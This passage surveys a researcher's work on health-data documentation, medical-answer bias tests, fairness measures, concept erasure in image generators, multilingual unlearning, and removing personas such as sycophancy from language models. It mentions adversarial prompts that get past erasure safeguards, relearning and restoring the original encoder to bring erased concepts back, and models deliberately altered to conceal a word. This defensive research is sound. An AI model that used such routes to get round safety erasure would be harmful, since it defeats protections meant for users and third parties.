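These were first impressions from people who had no training in safety engineering and had heard a five-minute introduction to each method. Their doubts about incentives and speed are more convincing than the rest because they draw on daily experience, and an earlier study of eight participants by Martelaro and others had found the same obstacles. Rismani and colleagues added that neither method can settle whether a product should exist. An analysis might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it would not address the objection to automating such guesses at all.

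### Health data and medical answers

In medicine, Rostamzadeh has worked on documenting datasets and testing the answers of language models. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), in *Healthsheet*, adapted the datasheet to health data, with Katherine Heller of Google Research as last author. They interviewed 21 experts and tried the questionnaire on three public datasets. They added questions about dataset versions, since medical datasets often grow over many years, and about who could take part. A standard disability scale for multiple sclerosis, for example, was originally based on men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War. All the experts said they would use a Healthsheet if a dataset came with one, but they saw little reward for the people who would have to write it. Heller and Rostamzadeh also worked on EquityMedQA, a collection of seven datasets with 4,619 examples designed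 to provoke biased medical answers. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, used it to test Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model for medicine, and collected 17,099 human ratings across their study. Experts in health equity reported bias in 12.6 per cent of the model's answers to EquityMedQA questions, against 3.0 per cent for ordinary health questions. The difference shows that the questions provoke bias as intended, but the higher figure is not an estimate of bias in everyday use. On one mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8 per cent of answers, while equity experts reported it in 22.0 per cent.

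### The cascading disparity argument

Most research on unfair AI takes one problem at a time, such as lower accuracy or weaker privacy for a particular group. Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh (2024), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argued that these problems have a common root. Their subject was foundation models, which are large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The argument has five steps:

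1. Data about marginalised communities is scarce, and it also follows different and often complex patterns. A dialect, for instance, has its own regularities and varies among its speakers.
2. Training favours the majority. The program adjusts the model to reduce its average error, and when examples from different groups pull it in different directions, the larger group tends to win.
3. The model therefore forms a poor internal representation of the smaller groups. It loses distinctions that matter to them, so that different concepts may end up in almost the same place.
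4. Poor representation causes seven other disparities. For these groups the model performs worse, leaks more private data, breaks more easily, invents more facts, is harder to explain, gives more arbitrary answers and is less safe.
5. The disparities reinforce one another, so a separate remedy for each will not work.

Privacy illustrates the last two steps. A model trained on few examples of a group tends to memorise them, which makes it easier for an attacker to extract personal data. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting the influence of each example and adding random noise during training. However, earlier studies cited in the paper found that this protection lowers accuracy most for marginalised groups, so reducing the disparity in privacy worsens the disparity in accuracy.

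Farnadi and colleagues concluded that developers should intervene during training. They proposed measuring the quality of a model's internal representations, grouping similar data together, reserving part of the model's capacity for neglected groups, and collecting new data where the model is weakest. They thought that adding data indiscriminately would not remove the root cause, and that carefully worded prompts would not either, because they leave the model unchanged.

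The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. Scarce data could cause both the poor representation and the other disparities directly, in which case improving the representation might not help much. The paper notes that studies conflict on how bias inside a model relates to bias in the tasks it performs. Existing measures of internal bias may be too crude to reveal the connection, and the paper does criticise simple measures of distance between concepts, but its central claim would then remain untested until someone develops a better measure. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would keep the data fixed, improve the representation of one group and see whether the other disparities shrink.

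Grouping training data by community is also difficult in practice, because developers must first know which community each piece of data comes from. Methods for removing bad data can wrongly discard a marginalised community's data.

### What existing measures cover

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures for checking whether an AI system follows an ethical principle. The measures came from 257 papers, mostly published between 2017 and 2023. Fairness accounted for 46.4 per cent of the measures, transparency for 21.1, privacy for 14.2 and trust for 10.6. The other seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and sustainability, had only 79 measures between them.

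The team recorded which part of a system each measure examines, what hazard it might reveal and which of the five types of harm could follow. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For example, a measure called disparate impact divides the success rate of a disadvantaged group by that of an advantaged one. If a bank approves 30 per cent of loan applications from the first group and 50 per cent from the second, the result is 0.6. This is a warning sign because a common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8, but the ratio does not measure what happened to the people the bank turned down.

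Only 26.9 per cent of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where the threshold should lie. Most measures assessed the model or its output, and about a quarter assessed how people interact with that output. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. They also found no measures of technology-facilitated violence, such as stalking, or of cultural and political harm to society. Only a few papers, on energy use and carbon emissions, dealt with monitoring a system over time.

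The existence of 367 fairness measures does not mean that any of them is good, and the review left out qualitative assessments, which may be better suited to dignity. It also focused on systems built for particular applications, so it is a weaker guide to how developers test today's general-purpose models. Sorting the measures required judgement because many fitted several types of harm, and the team followed the wording of the original papers. The absence of any link to experienced harm is harder to excuse, since many of the papers gave preventing harm as their motive. The team published the full dataset with an interactive chart, so others can check the sorting or look for a measure that suits their system.

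This gives people who evaluate AI systems a reason to start with a possible harm and work back to where it might arise. A team testing the English filter could agree on a limit for how many new or community-specific words it removes, then measure how many it does remove. The team could then ask artists who use those words whether the tool works for them, and repeat both checks whenever the filter changes. Regulators could ask for the same information. The European Union's AI Act and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, both rely on measurement, but a fairness score is of little use to an inspector who does not know what threshold the company set, why it chose it and whether anyone consulted the people affected.

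## Current role and research on training data, erasure and unlearning

As of December 2026, Rostamzadeh holds posts at Google Research, Mila and McGill's School of Computer Science. Her Mila profile gives her current focus as data attribution in large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of material, such as text and pictures. Data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour back to the training data that caused it. If an image generator keeps putting Maasai people in the wrong clothes, for example, attribution would identify the photographs or captions responsible. The surest check would be to retrain the model without those examples and compare the results, but training a large model even once is very expensive. The recent papers on the profile deal with related questions, such as what a model has memorised and how to remove something from it, but none is mainly about attribution.

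The profile also lists AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, among her research topics. However, Google Research's staff page, in a copy from May 2026, still lists her in the Responsible AI team. Mila's French profile names Google Brain's Ethical AI team in her title and the Responsible AI team in her biography. It describes her work as mainly on the social implications of machine learning and the development of fair systems, and its topics do not include alignment. The French profile is probably out of date, since its account of her workshops stops in 2023. The current profile still describes reliability and societal implications as a substantial part of her work.

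Throughout this period, Rostamzadeh has often worked with Golnoosh Farnadi of McGill and Mila and Mohammad Havaei of Google Research, who wrote the cascading disparity paper with her. ML Anthology's page *Rostamzadeh, Negar* lists six conference and workshop papers by her from 2024 and 2025. Farnadi co-wrote five of them and Havaei four.

### The geometry of generative models

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion works with latent vectors, lists of numbers that a component called the decoder turns into pictures. Similar vectors usually give similar pictures. Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, measured what the decoder does to small neighbourhoods of vectors. They used three measures:

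- Local scaling (ψ) is how much a neighbourhood expands when its vectors become pictures. Where it expands a lot, the pictures are spread thinly and the model is unlikely to produce any particular one.
- Local rank (ν) is roughly the number of independent ways in which the picture can vary.
- Local complexity (δ) is how often the decoder's behaviour changes within the neighbourhood, which indicates how bumpy the mapping is.

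In a small enough region the decoder behaves almost like a single matrix. The matrix stretches the neighbourhood by different factors σᵢ in different directions, and the first two measures follow from those factors:

ψ = Σ log σᵢ and ν = exp(−Σ αᵢ log αᵢ), where αᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ

Suppose there are only two directions. If the decoder stretches both by a factor of 2, the area grows fourfold, so ψ is log 4, or 1.39, and ν is 2. If it stretches one by a factor of 4 and leaves the other unchanged, the area still grows fourfold, so ψ is the same, but ν falls to 1.65 because most of the variation is now in one direction.

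The team computed the measures for 20,000 photographs from ImageNet. Pictures with low scaling tended to concentrate on one subject, while those with high scaling had busier backgrounds. Blurring a photograph lowered its scaling and adding noise raised it. Across 50,000 real and generated pictures, diversity increased with scaling up to the middle of the range and then fell, so scaling is not a simple score for quality. The team could still use it to control Stable Diffusion's output. Steering the model towards higher scaling added texture and variety, while steering it towards lower scaling blurred backgrounds.

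They also returned to memorisation, which the 2021 workshop had discussed without a way to detect it. They took 100 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training pictures and 100 ordinary captions, and tracked the measures over the 50 steps in which each picture forms. On average, the paths for the memorised prompts were clearly smoother and more contracted. The measures require only the model itself. *On The Local Geometry of Deep Generative Manifolds* (2024), an earlier workshop paper, had already aimed to evaluate a generator without its training data or human judges.

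A difference between averages does not show how often a judgment about a single prompt would be wrong. The measures also can't identify which training picture the model copied, which data attribution requires. They require a lot of computation for large models, and they are approximations for Stable Diffusion because the theory is exact only for piecewise-linear networks.

### How concept erasure works

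In a text-to-image model, a text encoder converts the prompt into a numerical code, and an image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the code. Concept erasure alters the weights, the values learned in training, so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. Developers might use it to prevent sexual images, imitations of a living artist or pictures of a real person. Filtering prompts is easier, but users can reword a request to get past a filter, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch the filter off.

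Methods differ, but erasing "cat" typically involves these steps:

1. Collect prompts that should produce a cat.
2. Choose an anchor, which is what the model should treat those prompts as. It can be an empty prompt or the same scene without the cat.
3. Adjust the weights until the cat prompts lead to much the same result as the anchor.
4. Meanwhile, penalise changes to a retain set of things that should survive, such as a sample of everyday captions.
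5. Check that the cat has gone, that "kitten" and "tabby" no longer bring it back, and that everything else still works.

It is hard to check that erasing one concept from an image generator leaves everything else intact, because a model's representation of a cat overlaps with its representation of a tiger. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a test called EraseBench around such overlaps. Its more than 100 concepts cover four relationships: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of one category (goldfish and guppy), and pairs that people mention together (sun and moon). The team used language models and ImageNet's categories to find candidates, then dropped any that image generators could not already draw reliably. Each concept has more than ten prompts, and the team generated ten pictures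 per prompt.

They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and checked the resulting pictures with CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. A good result is a low percentage for the erased concept and a high one for its neighbours.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
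|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

No method does well on every measure. Receler removes the target most thoroughly, but it also removes about two thirds of the model's ability to imitate similar artists. UCE does the least damage to related concepts, but the erased object still appears in 42 per cent of the images whose prompts request it. Erasing Degas also made the model worse at imitating Mary Cassatt's style, and erasing koalas made it worse at depicting tree kangaroos.

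Pictures that still showed the right subject often had new faults, such as misplaced limbs. Eleven people from the team's institution each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that nobody had tried to erase. They usually preferred the original model's picture to the one made after erasure by UCE, the gentlest method.

Adding tigers and panthers to the retain set when erasing cats preserved more of these neighbouring concepts, though not their full quality, and cats gradually reappeared in the output as the team added more neighbours. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better, raising an automatic score for the absence of visual faults from 71.9 to 78.3 per cent.

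Amara and colleagues concluded that many current methods are not ready for real-world use. They deliberately tested neighbours close to the target, so their figures measure damage near it and would overstate the damage to an average prompt. The figures also come from a single, fairly old model. But damage to neighbours matters in practice. If a painter asks a company to remove her style, painters who work in a similar way are the most likely to lose theirs, even though they didn't ask for it to be removed.

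### Does TEA solve the problem?

Rostamzadeh co-wrote *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an erasure method that retrains only the text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged. For nudity, their main target, the researchers used a language model to write 50 prompts and five harmless versions of each, giving 250 pairs. As in a GAN, they trained a discriminator to tell the encodings of the two kinds of prompt apart, and trained the encoder to make them indistinguishable. A second term in the training objective keeps the encodings of harmless prompts close to the originals. The process takes about five seconds on one graphics processor.

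The reasoning behind it is a simple bound. Let R(concept) be the chance that the altered model draws the unwanted thing when given a prompt that asks for it, and R(harmless) the same chance for a harmless prompt. Then

R(concept) ≤ R(harmless) + ½d

where ½d is the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable family can achieve between the two kinds of prompt. Suppose harmless prompts produce nudity 1 per cent of the time, and the best classifier flags 30 per cent of the explicit prompts and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The gap is 10 points, so explicit prompts can succeed at most 11 per cent of the time. The guarantee applies on average to a given distribution of prompts. It does not cover a prompt that an attacker has designed to be unusual, so the claim of robustness rests on experiments.

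Those experiments used three published collections of adversarial prompts, which are worded to get past safeguards. The prompts succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.1 per cent of the time after TEA. The best earlier method, DES, reduced the rate to 1.2 per cent, so TEA's advantage on that model is more in speed and picture quality. TEA's lead is much larger on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the prompts succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 24.9 per cent for DES.

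TEA only partly addresses the EraseBench finding. Farashah and colleagues did not run EraseBench, but they did check for some side effects. When they erased ten celebrities, a face detector recognised them in under 1 per cent of pictures, while recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8 to 82.6 per cent. This loss is modest, but the team did not choose the 100 for their resemblance to the ten.

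For artists, they measured how far pictures changed on a scale where 0 means no visible difference. Using TEA to erase Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 changed pictures in his style by 0.40 and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.18. AdvUnlearn, one of the methods that did badly with similar artists in EraseBench, scored 0.40 and 0.22 on the same test. TEA changed other artists' pictures less than AdvUnlearn did, but still nearly half as much as the pictures it targeted. For nudity, the quality check used everyday captions, which are a weak test of the effect on related images such as swimwear, classical sculpture or medical drawings.

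The tests also don't cover attackers who change the model itself. Farashah and colleagues leave relearning, in which someone retrains the altered model on a few examples to bring the concept back, for future work. A person who has the model's files could more easily put the original text encoder back, because the image generator can still draw everything it could before. TEA therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes it. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a broader benchmark in which many methods that withstand text prompts fail when an attacker can supply a learned code instead of words.

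### Unlearning in ten languages

Concept erasure is a form of machine unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers of language models have legal reasons to want this, since European law gives people a right to have personal data erased. Most studies of unlearning have used English. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model is questioned in a different language after unlearning. The study used Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Korean and Indonesian.

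For facts, they used an existing set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only know them from the experiment. The team translated the questions by machine, trained the model on all of them, and then tried to remove two authors in one language at a time. The basic method minimises

loss = −CE(forget) + CE(retain)

Cross-entropy (CE) is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the probability of correct answers about the two authors, while the other term keeps the probability of correct answers about the remaining 198 high.

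Unlearning mainly affected the language in which the team applied it. For example, after unlearning in English, the model named a different prize when asked in English what an invented author had won, but still gave the original answer, the Prix Goncourt, when asked in French. There were large exceptions, often in only one direction between two languages. Unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the correct English answers to 20% of its earlier value, while unlearning in English cut that of the correct Russian answers to 38%.

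Similar grammar predicted the spread better than similar sounds did, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. Grammatical similarity still accounts for only 12 to 16 per cent of the variation, too little to determine which languages are safe to skip. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a separate study, also found that the effect spreads unevenly and depends on how closely the languages are related. Its evidence gives more weight to the amount of training data in each language.

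The results for stereotypes were different. The team turned a collection of national stereotypes into multiple-choice questions, such as the nationality of a person described only as wealthy, and trained the model to choose "Unknown". Training in English alone reduced stereotyped answers in all the languages tested. The paper's general conclusion, that unlearning has little effect across languages, therefore fits the facts about authors better than it fits the stereotypes. One possible reason is that the model can apply a habit of choosing "Unknown" in any language, whereas a fact about one author is tied to particular words. If so, the model may have learned how to answer this kind of question while keeping the underlying association, and open-ended questions would help to test this. The comparison is also imperfect because the model was more biased in some languages than in others before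 the training.

### Unlearning a persona

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) centres on what a model has really lost after unlearning. A persona here is a way of responding that recurs across subjects, such as flattering the user. A company can train its chatbot to be helpful by default, but an instruction can still make it flatter users, and people who download a model can remove any controls outside the weights. The team wanted to change the weights themselves so that a persona is hard to bring out, even if the model can still describe it.

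Their benchmark covers six models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as respectful for impolite. The model answers the same questions when told to adopt the persona and when told to adopt its counterpart, which gives 400 matched pairs for training. The test uses 50 new questions and five newly worded pairs of instructions. Another language model scores how strongly the unwanted persona still shows, whether the counterpart remains and whether the answers make sense. Standard tests measure general ability.

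Ordinary unlearning methods failed in two ways when the team tried to remove the impolite persona from Llama 3.1 8B. One method, NPO, made the model much less likely to reproduce its old rude answers, but the score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100 because the model gave different rude answers instead. Two other methods scored about 74 and 75 for forgetting, but they left the model producing gibberish, and its answers scored about 1 out of 100 for quality. A test that measured only rudeness would count both methods as successes.

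The team's method, PACE, compares the model's internal state when it gives rude and respectful answers to the same question. The difference defines a direction, and training pushes the state away from the rude end while keeping the rest of it close to the state behind the respectful answer. Li and colleagues report that this consistently suppressed the personas and kept answers coherent, but moderately reduced general ability. Their formal definition of success requires the persona to stay weak under every possible instruction that asks for it, which no finite set of test prompts can establish. The same language model also filtered the training pairs and graded the results, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both.

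PACE changes what a model already does, and later training might undo that change. Another paper on Rostamzadeh's Mila list, "Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing", describes a method, applied before release, for making a model resist such training. The method puts the relevant parts of the network into a state where new examples have almost no effect on them.

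Unwanted changes to a model have to be found before they can be removed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow subject. An existing tool, the crosscoder, describes both versions with one dictionary of internal features. Most of that dictionary describes what the versions share, so the tool tends to miss a small change that has a large effect on behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that may differ, and is also trained to predict the difference between the two versions. The team tested it on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for instance by teaching them false facts or training them to conceal a word. To check that a feature caused the behaviour, they strengthened or weakened it and compared the model's answers. The method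 found such features across the ten models and did better than earlier tools of its type, but only matched the best method of a different kind.

### Statements on AI safety

Rostamzadeh's Mila profile and Google staff page contain no first-person statement on AI safety in general, catastrophic risk or regulation. The Mila profile lists AI alignment as a topic but doesn't give her position on it. When she spoke in 2020 about vision systems that could do harm, she was concerned with communities the systems failed to serve. The warning that erasure methods are not ready for use comes from a paper with 15 authors, and the case for removing personas from published models comes from one with seven. Neither paper shows what she personally thinks about how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it.
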